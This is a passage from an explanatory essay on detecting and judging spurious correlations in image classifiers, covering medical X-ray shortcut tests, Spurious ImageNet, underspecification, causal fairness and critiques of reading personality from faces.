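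Suppose a network's second-to-last layer produces only two numbers, a and b, and its last layer adds them to get a disease score, with a higher score meaning that disease is more likely. If a man's X-ray gives a = 3 and b = 1, and a woman's gives a = 1 and b = 3, both get a score of 4. A new last layer that computes a − b gives 2 for the man and −2 for the woman, so it can tell them apart even though this difference doesn't affect the disease score. One common network for X-rays has 1,024 such numbers, so they can hold a lot of information that its last layer doesn't use.

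Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. If nobody can recover the attribute, the last layer probably isn't using it, but even highly accurate recovery doesn't show that it is. The user also has to decide how accurate the recovery must be for the attribute to count as encoded, and how complex the new layer may be, since a more complex layer can recover more.

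Running many detection methods strengthens the evidence that a network encodes a sensitive attribute. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, put more than 20 methods into one software package and benchmarked 13 of them. The methods require the network's internal numbers, the labels and each patient's sensitive attribute. Some train a program to recover the attribute, some check whether patients from the same group cluster together, and others compare predictions between groups.

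Cajas and colleagues first tried 12 of the methods on artificial data, in which they could set the size of the difference between two groups (the thirteenth method needs two attributes). Three methods raised an alarm every time, even when the groups did not differ. Four never did, however large the difference, because they depend on training behaviour or predictions that the artificial data didn't reproduce. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. That rule still caught medium and large differences but missed the smallest, which only five methods flagged.

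The seven-out-of-12 rule in effect requires agreement among only four of five methods, because three of the 12 always raised an alarm and four never did. On chest X-rays from two hospitals, 5 to 8 of the 13 methods flagged the patients' sex. Without the three that always raise an alarm, the count was 2 to 5 out of 10, compared with 7 out of 10 for the link between blond hair and gender in CelebA.

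Cajas and colleagues found that simple linear programs recovered sex from most of the X-ray models but missed race, which other methods flagged. They suggest that the networks store race in a more scattered form. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one behind Bias-to-Text), gives a reason to doubt this. Using far more X-rays from one of the same hospitals, they recovered race with linear programs at an average AUC of 0.83. The earlier miss may have come from the small sample or the chosen cut-off.

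ShortKit-ML users have to choose the cut-offs, the number of methods that must agree and the patient groups. Cajas and colleagues merged all non-White patients in one of their two X-ray collections into a single group, which may hide differences within it. They also warn that detecting an attribute this way doesn't prove that the model relies on it or that anyone is harmed.

### Changing the picture

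The most direct test of reliance uses a counterfactual image, an edited copy in which one feature changes and the rest stays the same. Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.92 to the label "cow" for a photograph of a cow in a meadow. Someone replaces the grass with asphalt without changing the cow, and the probability falls to 0.41. The drop of 0.51 measures how much the classifier relied on the grass in that photograph. By repeating the test on a few hundred photographs, the tester can calculate the average drop and the share of predicted labels that change.

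A control helps, such as replacing one meadow with another. If that swap lowers the probability by 0.10, part of the original drop probably came from the editing itself. The tester still has to choose the replacement and decide how large a drop matters.

Keeping the rest of the image the same is harder when the feature is part of a person. Making a face look older changes the skin and hair together, and an editing program may add glasses because older people in its own training images often wore them. Nobody knows which pixels to edit to change a patient's race in an X-ray.

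Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove parts of the image instead, which avoids having to invent a replacement. Vision transformers are networks that cut an image into patches, here 196 of them, and can still process it when one is missing. Kang and colleagues delete each patch in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls:

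Δₖ = (probability with all patches) − (probability without patch k)

ImageNet includes a box that an annotator drew around the object. Kang and colleagues divide the largest Δ outside the box by the largest Δ inside it. A result above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

The three networks tested had the same architecture but different training methods. On photographs that all three classified correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for ordinary training with labels, 0.68 for MAE and 0.35 for DINO. So networks with the same architecture can rely on the surroundings to quite different degrees. The classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest averages, between about 2.6 and 5.

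Some high ratios came from watermarks, which are clearly irrelevant, but others came from how annotators drew the boxes. In one photograph of rapeseed the box covered a few plants, and in another it covered the entire field. A ping-pong ball can be so small that it fills only one patch. The ratio therefore measures reliance on whatever the annotator left outside the box, and a person has to look at the picture to decide whether that reliance is a problem.

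Deleting one patch at a time can also miss a clue that appears in several places, because the classifier can still use the remaining copies. Clues to race in X-rays probably appear in several places, since the networks could identify race from so little of the image.

### Accuracy group by group

Edited images can show that a classifier relies on grass, but not how many mistakes result or which photographs they affect. Testers can find out both by calculating the accuracy of each group separately, as in the earlier example of cats and couches. Take the 1,000 photographs used earlier to explain the phi coefficient, and suppose that a classifier gives these results:

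| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, grass | 150 | 147 | 98% |
| Cow, no grass | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| No cow, grass | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| No cow, no grass | 650 | 643 | 99% |
| All | 1,000 | 915 | 91.5% |

The classifier's worst-group accuracy is 40%, far below its average of 91.5%. Its errors also form a pattern, since it misses cows without grass and reports cows in empty meadows. It finds 167 of the 200 cows, or 83.5%. In a place where a quarter of the cows stood on grass instead of three quarters, it would find only 54.5% if its accuracy in each group stayed the same.

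The 40% figure is based on 50 photographs, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. Finer groups would contain fewer photographs, making each estimate less certain, and the lowest of many uncertain estimates tends to be below its true value. Somebody also has to choose the groups and label the feature in every test image. A low score doesn't prove that the classifier relies on grass, because the cows on asphalt might all have been photographed at night, and the darkness could have caused the errors.

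Similar problems affect comparisons between patients. Glocker and colleagues measured how often a network wrongly reported that an X-ray showed no disease, which could leave an illness untreated. They set its threshold so that this happened for 20% of all X-rays that did show disease. For Black patients, the rate was 23% in one collection of X-rays and 25% in another.

But the Black patients were younger on average, and more of their X-rays were free of disease. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in age and disease frequency, the two rates fell to 20% and 21%, so much of the gap had apparently come from the make-up of the test sets. Matching did not remove the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs. In the first collection, the network detected 71% of these cases in Black patients and 77% in White patients before matching, and 72% and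 78% after.

Matching involves a choice too. If Black patients at a hospital really are younger, age-matched figures help explain the gap, but the unmatched figures are closer to what those patients will experience.

### The feature without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives the strictest technical test of harm. It defines a spurious feature as harmful if the feature by itself makes the classifier predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture.

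The best-known example from Neuhaus and colleagues is the hummingbird. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The team found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds that four different networks all labelled "hummingbird". Some showed bees sitting on the feeder, but the feeder affected the label more than the bees did, even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

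To search all 1,000 classes, they split the score a network gives each class into components that capture how the training images of that class differ from one another. For each component, software started with a plain grey image and changed the pixels to increase that component. For one hummingbird component, the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird. This method works only with a network trained to resist tiny manipulations of its input, because an ordinary network would produce meaningless noise.

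A machine-learning researcher looked at ten components per class, along with the training photographs that activated each one most. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, spread over 233 classes.

For each of 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature but not the object. They published the photographs as Spurious ImageNet, which anyone can use to test an ImageNet classifier. The score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a photograph of the class above one that shows only the feature. The network used for the search averaged 0.630, so in about 37% of such pairs it ranked the photograph without the object higher.

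Stronger networks scored higher. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate labels for some of these features, including bird feeders. The features found in one network also misled others, which suggests that the training photographs are the main cause. The scores don't measure how often the mistake happens in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four networks had already misclassified it.

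The test misses features that affect the prediction only when the object is also present. A classifier that labels an image "cow" only when it contains both a cow and grass would pass, because it wouldn't label an empty meadow "cow", but it would fail to recognize a cow on a road. The test is also of little use for age, sex or race, because a chest X-ray can't show these without showing the patient.

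The test can also be too severe. ImageNet's 1,000 classes don't include bird feeders, so a network that must pick one of them can't label an empty feeder correctly. The photographs with bees are stronger evidence because a correct label was available. "Harmful" here describes the classifier's behaviour, not its consequences. The user still decides what belongs to the object and how confident a wrong answer has to be to count as harmful.

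*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) adopts this definition of harm, but its test instead measures whether the background can override the dog in the classifier's prediction, since every picture contains a dog. The 152,064 computer-generated pictures show four breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, nearly all the bulldogs in the training pictures are in a jungle and nearly all the dachshunds are in the mountains. The test pictures then show bulldogs in the mountains.

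A standard network got 98% to 99% right on familiar combinations but only 71% in this version, where it mistook some bulldogs for dachshunds. It got 53% and 59% in two versions that linked pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. A background may mislead the classifier only when a dog is present. This test can catch that, but the feeder test would miss it. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by how badly a standard network did, so the percentages are useful for comparing training methods but are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary photographs.

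### Shortcut testing

Both tests assume that the classifier should ignore the feature altogether. That makes sense for mountains behind a dog, but a patient's age is often medically relevant. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a narrower definition. An attribute's effect counts as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and the user decides how much improvement is considerable.

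Their method trains many versions of a network that encode age to different degrees, then checks whether the versions that encode it more strongly are less fair. They developed it on chest X-rays from the NIH, mainly for detecting effusion, or fluid around the lungs.

1. **Add a second prediction head.** A network for this task has shared layers, which turn the X-ray into internal numbers, and a last layer, or head, which turns those numbers into a probability of effusion. Brown and colleagues attach a second head that predicts the patient's age from the same numbers.

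2. **Scale the gradient from the age head.** A gradient shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The shared layers follow both gradients, but the tester multiplies the one for age by a chosen number λ:

   change in shared layers ∝ −(gradient of effusion loss + λ · gradient of age loss)

If λ is positive, the shared layers learn to encode age more strongly. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary effusion detector. If λ is negative, the shared layers change in the direction that makes age harder to predict. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, for a total of 125.

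3. **Measure the encoding.** They freeze the shared layers of each network, train a new layer to predict age, and record its average error in years. A small error means strong encoding. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years, while guessing the average age for everyone was off by 13.6. Ordinary effusion detectors were off by 11.9.

4. **Measure the unfairness.** One fitted curve describes how the chance of detecting a real effusion changes with the patient's age, and another does the same for false alarms. The average steepness of the two curves, ignoring their direction, is called the separation, s. Over Δ years, performance changes by a factor of roughly e^(s·Δ). With s = 0.02, that is e^0.2, or about 22% per decade.

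5. **Compare the two rankings.** They rank the networks by age error and by separation, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

   ρ = 1 − 6 · Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

   where n is the number of networks and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of network i. If the networks use age as a shortcut, those with larger age errors should be fairer, which makes ρ negative.

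To check that the method worked, Brown and colleagues also made two altered versions of the training data. For the biased version, they preferentially dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the age difference between patients with and without effusion. For the balanced version, they dropped patients until the ages roughly matched. They later applied the method to a skin-disease classifier, focusing on acne.

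| Task and training data | Difference in average age | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.224 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years | −0.668 |
| Effusion, balanced data | close to 0 | 0.116 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 (not significant) |

The effusion results are what one would expect if the method works. The shortcut was weak when the age difference in the data was small, strong when the difference was larger, and undetectable when the ages were balanced.

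These experiments also show that measuring encoding alone isn't enough to distinguish networks with small disparities from those with large ones. Brown and colleagues selected networks that encoded age about equally strongly, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on the balanced data and 47% in those trained on the biased data, though both sets of X-rays came from the same collection.

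Brown and colleagues also tested whether race acted as a shortcut in detecting cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in another collection. They treated race as a social category with no legitimate role in this diagnosis. Here they measured encoding by the AUC for predicting race, where a higher value means stronger encoding, so a shortcut would appear as a positive correlation, and they found one of 0.469. Some of the 125 networks were fairer than the ordinary ones and just as accurate, whereas reducing the encoding of age in the biased effusion data had slightly lowered performance.

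For acne, by contrast, changing how strongly the network encoded age made no consistent difference to fairness. Without that test, one would probably have blamed a shortcut, because acne patients were much younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance differed by up to 53% per decade, with many missed cases among older patients. Acne may look different in older patients, there may have been too few examples of it, or the labels may have been worse. More or better data would then help, while suppressing age probably would not.

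The acne result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because −0.177 isn't far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. Only the effusion result passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which depends on how many networks the tester trains. With twice as many, −0.177 would have passed too. Brown and colleagues say the method detects whether a shortcut is present and does not measure how strong it is, so a small correlation in either direction deserves caution.

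The user also chooses the measure of fairness and the lowest acceptable performance. Brown and colleagues excluded X-ray networks with an AUC below 0.8 and call that limit arbitrary. Their measure of separation detects a steady rise or fall with age, so it could miss a network that performs poorly for both the youngest and oldest patients. The values of λ have to produce a wide range of encoding, or the correlation is unreliable. The tester needs the patients' ages, the training data and the means to train over a hundred networks, which a hospital that buys a finished product usually doesn't have.

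### Removing the attribute from a finished model

Kim and colleagues use a method that needs less computation and leaves the network unchanged. They used 230,697 chest X-rays from one US hospital, six image models not previously trained on these X-rays, and 24 patient attributes, including 20 illnesses. For each attribute, they subtracted from the model's internal numbers whatever a linear formula could predict from that attribute. They then trained a new last layer to detect findings such as pneumonia, and measured how much lower its AUC was than that of a last layer trained on the original numbers.

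| Attribute | AUC for recovering the attribute | Average fall in AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing it barely lowered their performance. Removing heart failure lowered it more, even though heart failure was harder to recover from the models. The strength of the correlation between an attribute and a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in these drops, and the strength of encoding explained very little beyond that. Measuring correlations in the data may therefore be better than measuring encoding for deciding what to test first, although the acne case shows that a strong correlation doesn't always lead to a shortcut.

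Kim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the shortcut that Brown and colleagues found for race in detecting enlarged hearts, but the two teams measured different things. Brown and colleagues changed the encoding while the whole network was learning and measured fairness, whereas Kim and colleagues changed it afterwards and measured overall performance. Kim and colleagues' subtraction also removes only simple traces of an attribute, and a more flexible program could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. They trained a new last layer each time, so that layer could rely on other features instead. A small fall in performance therefore shows that the model can do without the attribute, not that the original last layer never used it.

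Removing race also barely improved fairness. The AUC gap between the racial groups with the best and worst results averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 afterwards. It grew to 0.079 when Kim and colleagues also removed heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. They attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings were in each group and how they appeared on the X-rays, and partly to chance in the smaller groups. A hospital that checked only whether a model uses race could therefore approve one that works less well for some patients.

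## Why no metric can settle whether a correlation is acceptable

Rules such as "remove every correlation with a phi above 0.3" or "accept any classifier with a worst-group accuracy above 80%" help developers sort a long list of correlations, but they can't decide which ones are harmful, for three reasons. Two correlations can have identical numbers even though one is harmful and the other is benign. Someone has to choose what matters before anyone can calculate the numbers. And many different classification rules fit the same training images, so the images don't show which one the developer wanted.

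### The same numbers for teeth and nurses

The 1,000 photographs of cows and grass gave a phi of about 0.49. The same counts could describe two other collections, one for training a smile detector and one for training a nurse detector:

| Smile detector | Nurse detector | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, teeth visible | Nurse, woman | 150 |
| Smiling, teeth hidden | Nurse, man | 50 |
| Not smiling, teeth visible | Other job, woman | 150 |
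| Not smiling, teeth hidden | Other job, man | 650 |

Phi is again 0.49 for both, because the formula uses only these four counts. Most people would accept the link between teeth and smiles but at least hesitate over the one between women and nurses. Many people show their teeth when they smile, but a nurse need not be a woman. The mistakes also have different consequences. A camera that misses a closed-mouth smile spoils a snapshot, while a photo service that tags a female surgeon "nurse" repeats a stereotype about women.

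Another statistic won't help if it uses the same counts. Mutual information, for example, measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label:

I = Σ p(f, y) · log₂ [ p(f, y) / (p(f) · p(y)) ]

Here p(f, y) is the share of photographs with a given combination of feature and label, p(f) is the share with that feature, and p(y) is the share with that label. The result is about 0.16 bits for both collections. Worst-group accuracy will also match if the two classifiers make the same number of mistakes in each row.

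Whether a correlation is acceptable can also depend on the setting. If a bank asks customers to smile at the camera to prove they are present, a detector that relies on visible teeth could lock out people with facial paralysis. The correlation between teeth and smiles is then harmful, although its phi is still 0.49.

Even in data richer than four counts, spurious features can be more informative about the label than core ones. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for instructing a model in words about which evidence to use. Its data tag features as "core" or "spurious" for the task. One collection pairs film posters with plot summaries, labelled by genre, and two others show actors expressing emotions. When the researchers ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label, several of the top 20 were mostly spurious. In the film data, the look of the poster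 and the setting it showed were more informative about genre than several groups that were mostly core. In one of the emotion collections, surface appearance and visual effects ranked above small facial movements.

They also compared how well the labels could be told apart using only core features or only spurious ones. On one measure the two sets came out almost equal, and the spurious features sometimes did better. On another, the core features were slightly ahead, but that measure is indirect because it counts how often feature groups came up in written instructions and doesn't examine the images. Both comparisons needed the tags, so somebody had to decide which features were spurious before anyone could find out that the statistics didn't show it.

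### Choices that come before the number

Whether a classifier meets the rule that worst-group accuracy must exceed 80% depends on how the tester chooses the groups. The cow classifier described earlier fails when the tester also groups the photographs by whether they show grass, because its accuracy is 40% for cows without grass. A tester who didn't think of grass might divide the photographs only into "cow" and "no cow", and the same classifier would pass with 83.5% and 93.5%.

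Somebody also has to choose the future data. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray experiment, balancing the training set made the network worse at the two original hospitals but better in Indiana. A hospital in Indiana should want that change, but Mount Sinai might reasonably refuse it if it uses the network only on its own patients and those patients don't change. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that parties with different interests, including developers and intended users, should each define such tests. This would involve more people, but they would still have to choose which data to use.

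The third choice is how much loss to tolerate. Suppose that retraining the cow classifier raises its accuracy on cows without grass from 40% to 70%, but lowers it on photographs with neither cow nor grass from 99% to 96%. It now finds 15 more cows and raises 19 more false alarms, so overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 91.1%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of each mistake:

15 · (cost of a missed cow) > 19 · (cost of a false alarm)

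The new classifier is better if missing a cow is more than about 1.27 times as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true for a camera that warns drivers, but it may not be for a farmer who has to walk out to the field after every alert. The ratio depends on how the classifier is used, so it can't be determined from the photographs.

All measurement involves choices, and metrics are still worth using, just as thermometers are useful even though doctors had to agree on what counts as a fever. Once a hospital has written down the groups, the sites and the tolerable loss, a test can show that a classifier fails, and a vendor can't argue the result away. But the result still depends on a judgement that people made earlier, which is easy to forget when the cut-off is a default setting in somebody else's software.

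### Many rules fit the same photographs

Geirhos and colleagues' stars and moons could be told apart by shape, position or number of white pixels. Treat each of these as a yes-or-no feature. In the training images all three always agree, so the network encounters only two of the eight possible combinations. A complete rule has to give an answer for the other six as well, and there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill them in. All 64 rules classify every training image correctly, so the loss function can't separate them. For k features that always agree, the number of such rules is

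2^(2ᵏ − 2)

Five yes-or-no features allow more than a billion possible rules for sorting images into two classes. Networks tend to learn simple rules, but nothing in the images shows which one the developer intended.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this happens with full-sized networks. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on new images of the kind they were trained on. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary images, on artificially damaged ones and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

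| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The networks performed nearly identically on ordinary images. On pixelated ones, a network one standard deviation above the average got about 22% right, and one the same distance below got about 17%. A network's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. The damage was at the benchmark's highest severity level, so these figures probably exaggerate the differences a user would notice. On ObjectNet the networks had similar accuracies, but any two disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for the same classes in ImageNet. Some of this disagreement arises because networks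 that are mostly wrong can be wrong in many different ways.

The medical examples are milder but closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics, again varying only the random starting point of the last training stage. The AUC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten versions of a skin-disease classifier differed in how unevenly they performed across skin types, although the variation clearly exceeded chance for only one type, and the researchers call that result exploratory. A developer who trains one network and finds no disparity may therefore owe that result to the random seed, and the same finding may not hold for a retrained version, even if the training images stay the same.

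Underspecification differs from the case in which the unwanted rule improves performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict cancer in those images, so any network that performed as well as possible on the training task would have used it.

More data can narrow the choice of rules, as photographs of cows on asphalt would rule out identifying cows by grass. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour the application requires, and suggest that meeting such requirements need not lower ordinary accuracy. But someone has to decide what to require. A developer who adds photographs of male nurses to weaken the link between nurses and women has already decided that the link is unwelcome. Even a complete record of the developer's wishes would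 not settle whether a correlation is acceptable, because a classifier can do exactly what its developer intended and still be unacceptable to the people it classifies.

### Causal fairness starts from a verdict

Researchers who study causal fairness want to know how a sensitive attribute influences a decision, which counts alone don't show. They draw a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a well-known dispute about college admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for this, their admission rate was slightly higher than men's. The graph has one arrow directly from gender to admission and a second path from gender to choice of department to admission.

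Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if gender influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". If an applicant's choice of department is resolving, only a direct effect of gender on admission is a problem. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from the less crowded departments may not accept gender's influence on that choice as non-discriminatory, and would then see the same admission figures as evidence of discrimination.

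A proxy is the opposite, a variable such as a person's name that the sensitive attribute influences and that people decide should not affect the outcome. An analyst can suspect every path unless a resolving variable blocks it, or accept every path unless it runs through a proxy. The mathematics begins after that. Suppose that an image feature X rises by β whenever the proxy P rises by 1, and that the classifier's score is

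R = λₚ·P + λₓ·X

Raising P by 1 changes the score by λₚ + λₓ·β. Setting this to zero gives λₚ = −λₓ·β, so the score becomes

R = λₓ · (X − β·P)

This removes the proxy's influence and keeps the rest of X. The algebra would be the same if someone had labelled a harmless variable as a proxy.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) labels whole paths instead of variables. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths only:

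R(a) = R(a′ along Π, a elsewhere)

Here a is the person's actual attribute, a′ is the alternative, and Π is the set of unfair paths. If Π contains every path from the attribute to the decision, the attribute may have no influence.

Imagine a heart-disease classifier that gives men scores 0.10 higher than women on average. Men in this hospital are 20 percentage points more likely to show signs of the disease, and such signs raise the score by 0.30. Men are also 50 points more likely to have been X-rayed on an old scanner, whose traces raise the score by 0.08. In a simple linear model, the effect along each path is the product of its steps:

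- sex → signs of disease → score: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06
- sex → scanner → score: 0.50 × 0.08 = 0.04

| Verdict on the paths | Unfair effect of sex |
|---|---|
| Both unfair | 0.10 |
| Disease fair, scanner unfair | 0.04 |
| Both fair | 0 |

Most people would probably choose the middle row. *SPARC* (2024) likewise treats the influence of sex as legitimate when a disease mainly affects one sex. But a doctor might defend the bottom row if the old scanner is in a ward where patients are sicker. The graph and the coefficients are the same in all three rows.

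Researchers in this field mostly acknowledge that no metric can settle the question. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes the unfair paths as "user-specified" and notes that causal language can make value judgments more explicit. That can help two people arguing about the heart classifier see that they disagree about the scanner rather than the arithmetic. *PopResume* (2026), which tests AI systems that screen job applications, separates influence through job qualifications from influence through stand-ins for a person's group, and says that how to judge these paths depends on the legal and social context.

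### Reading character from faces

A correlation can be unacceptable even if it is real, holds up on new data and predicts something people care about. Attempts to infer character from photographs of faces are a good example, partly because their critics make two different objections.

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to score the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 people with MBAs from US business schools on the "Big 5" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Another team had trained the software on photographs of volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. In that team's tests, the correlation between photo scores and questionnaire scores was between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on the trait. Squaring these figures shows that the photo scores accounted for roughly 2% to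 13% of the differences in people's questionnaire scores.

Even such weak scores predicted career outcomes. Guenzel and colleagues ranked the graduates by the combination of traits that went with higher pay. In their first job after the degree, the top fifth earned more than the bottom fifth, by 8.4% among men and 11.8% among women. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photograph reduced the differences to 4.3% and 4.7%. The pay gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. In the 2026 version of the study, Guenzel and colleagues also report that people tend to end up in occupations that value their traits, and earn more when the two match.

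There are good reasons to doubt that the software measures personality. Guenzel and colleagues had no questionnaires from the graduates. Scores from LinkedIn pictures closely matched scores from student directory photographs taken about eight years earlier, but this shows only that the software scores the same face consistently, which doesn't make the scores accurate. A data company estimated the graduates' pay from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority, so the results are about which jobs people got. If employers already favour certain faces, a photograph would predict careers even if it revealed nothing about character.

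The news site Gizmodo called the study "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, had already described the revival of such methods as "ML-laundered junk science". *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) makes a similar case against an earlier study that rated the trustworthiness of faces in paintings, criticising its statistics and warning of harm to marginalised groups.

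A classifier can be objectionable even when it is accurate. Obschonka, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Entrepreneurs, and Privacy*, trained a network to pick out entrepreneurs from images. It was right 79.51% of the time, while 650 human experts and 133 trained participants did no better than chance. Obschonka and colleagues present this success as a privacy problem, because people should be able to decide for themselves whether to disclose their occupation. On that view, improving the network's accuracy makes the problem worse.

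Guenzel and colleagues say they don't advocate using their method in hiring, and their objection would apply even if the software satisfied a fairness metric. An employer could eliminate gaps in selection rates by programming the software to select the same share of applicants from every racial group and from each sex. But the software would still reject some White men in favour of others because of their faces, which they can hardly change. Guenzel and colleagues argue that selecting people by their faces violates their autonomy and weakens their incentive to work on their personalities, since the effort may not show in their faces.

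An employer could answer that business school graduates already take personality tests when they apply for jobs, and that applicants can find instructions online for faking them. A photograph is harder to fake, and the study suggests it predicts about as much as some things employers already use, such as school rank. If that is correct, the disagreement is about whether people should lose a job over something they can't change, and a larger sample won't resolve it. *Facing Identity* (2024) describes a proposal for US authorities at all levels to ban such systems altogether.

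### Could better methods find the right features?

Causal discovery software aims to work out the graph of causes from the data, so that nobody has to guess it. Bell and Wang report that some researchers consider this possible in principle for images, while others call it hopeless or feasible only in limited situations.

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that there is a general obstacle, even when people have already said which variables are resolving. For the proof, they construct two worlds. Both contain two equal-sized groups, with A = 1 for one and A = −1 for the other. Both also have an outcome Y and two measurements related by X₁ = X₂ + A.

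- In one world, the group influences X₁, and X₁ influences the outcome. X₂ is just X₁ with the group subtracted.
- In the other world, the group influences the outcome directly, and the outcome influences X₂. X₁ is just X₂ with the group added.

Kilbertus and colleagues choose the formulas so that every combination of group, measurements and outcome is as common in one world as in the other. The best predictor of the outcome is X₁ in both. Suppose people have accepted X₁ as resolving. The predictor then relies on an accepted variable if X₁ causes the outcome, but if the group causes the outcome, the same number comes from adding group membership to X₂, which nobody accepted. Because the data are distributed identically in both worlds, no statistic calculated from them can distinguish these cases.

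The proof relies on influences that cancel exactly, and under certain other conditions the answer can be found from the data. The proof therefore rules out a test that always works, but not every useful test. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that exact cancellation is not unusual, because designing a fair predictor often means cancelling one influence with another.

Even if causal discovery succeeded, the graph for Guenzel and colleagues' graduates might show that certain faces cause higher pay because employers prefer them. The relationship would be truly causal, but the employers' preference would be a good reason to object to using it. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues more generally that the evidence may not settle how to represent a complex social process, or how to judge it. Images also pose an earlier difficulty, because a photograph doesn't come with separate columns for "scanner" and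 "signs of disease". Somebody has to define and measure these before any software can draw arrows between them.

Testing in many environments is more promising, at least for technical failures. If a developer trains on X-rays from dozens of hospitals and keeps only the correlations that hold in all of them, the metal token should drop out without anyone having to think of it. But the chest drain could remain, because its link with collapsed lungs holds almost everywhere. Bell and Wang give a similar example from software that detects abusive text. Many minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so the link between mentioning them and abuse is stable. A filter that relies on this link will also flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

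Testing whether a correlation holds across environments can also flag a harmless one. A classifier for a camera fixed above one meadow can safely use the grass to find cows, although that correlation fails in most other places. Stability across environments is good evidence about where a classifier will work, but it's a poor guide to whether people should accept what it does there.

### AI models as judges

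Dammu, Feng and Shah (2023), in *Addressing Weak Decision Boundaries in Image Classification*, rejected the idea that a capable AI model could judge whether a correlation is acceptable. They used heatmaps to find which objects influenced a classifier of occupations. For "traffic cop", these included cars, motorcycles and trucks. They then picked out the questionable associations by hand, because they considered deciding which ones are inappropriate "highly subjective" and believed that "AI is incapable of making conscious or ethical calls".

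They asserted this without measuring it, and language models have improved a lot since 2023. A current model can explain why a nurse detector shouldn't rely on gender and point out that a study of nursing demographics might need to record gender. If the task is to predict what people would say about a correlation, it doesn't matter much whether the model is conscious, and experiments can measure how well it predicts.

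Such an experiment should measure the share of harmful correlations the model catches and the share of correlations it flags that people confirm as harmful. Overall agreement can mislead, because if people consider 50 of 1,000 correlations harmful, a model that always answers "benign" agrees with them in 95% of cases and catches none of the harmful ones. The experiment should also compare the model's agreement with people to their agreement with one another, since no model can match all of them when they disagree. The model's priors may also distort its judgments, as they probably did for Li and colleagues' agent SAIA.

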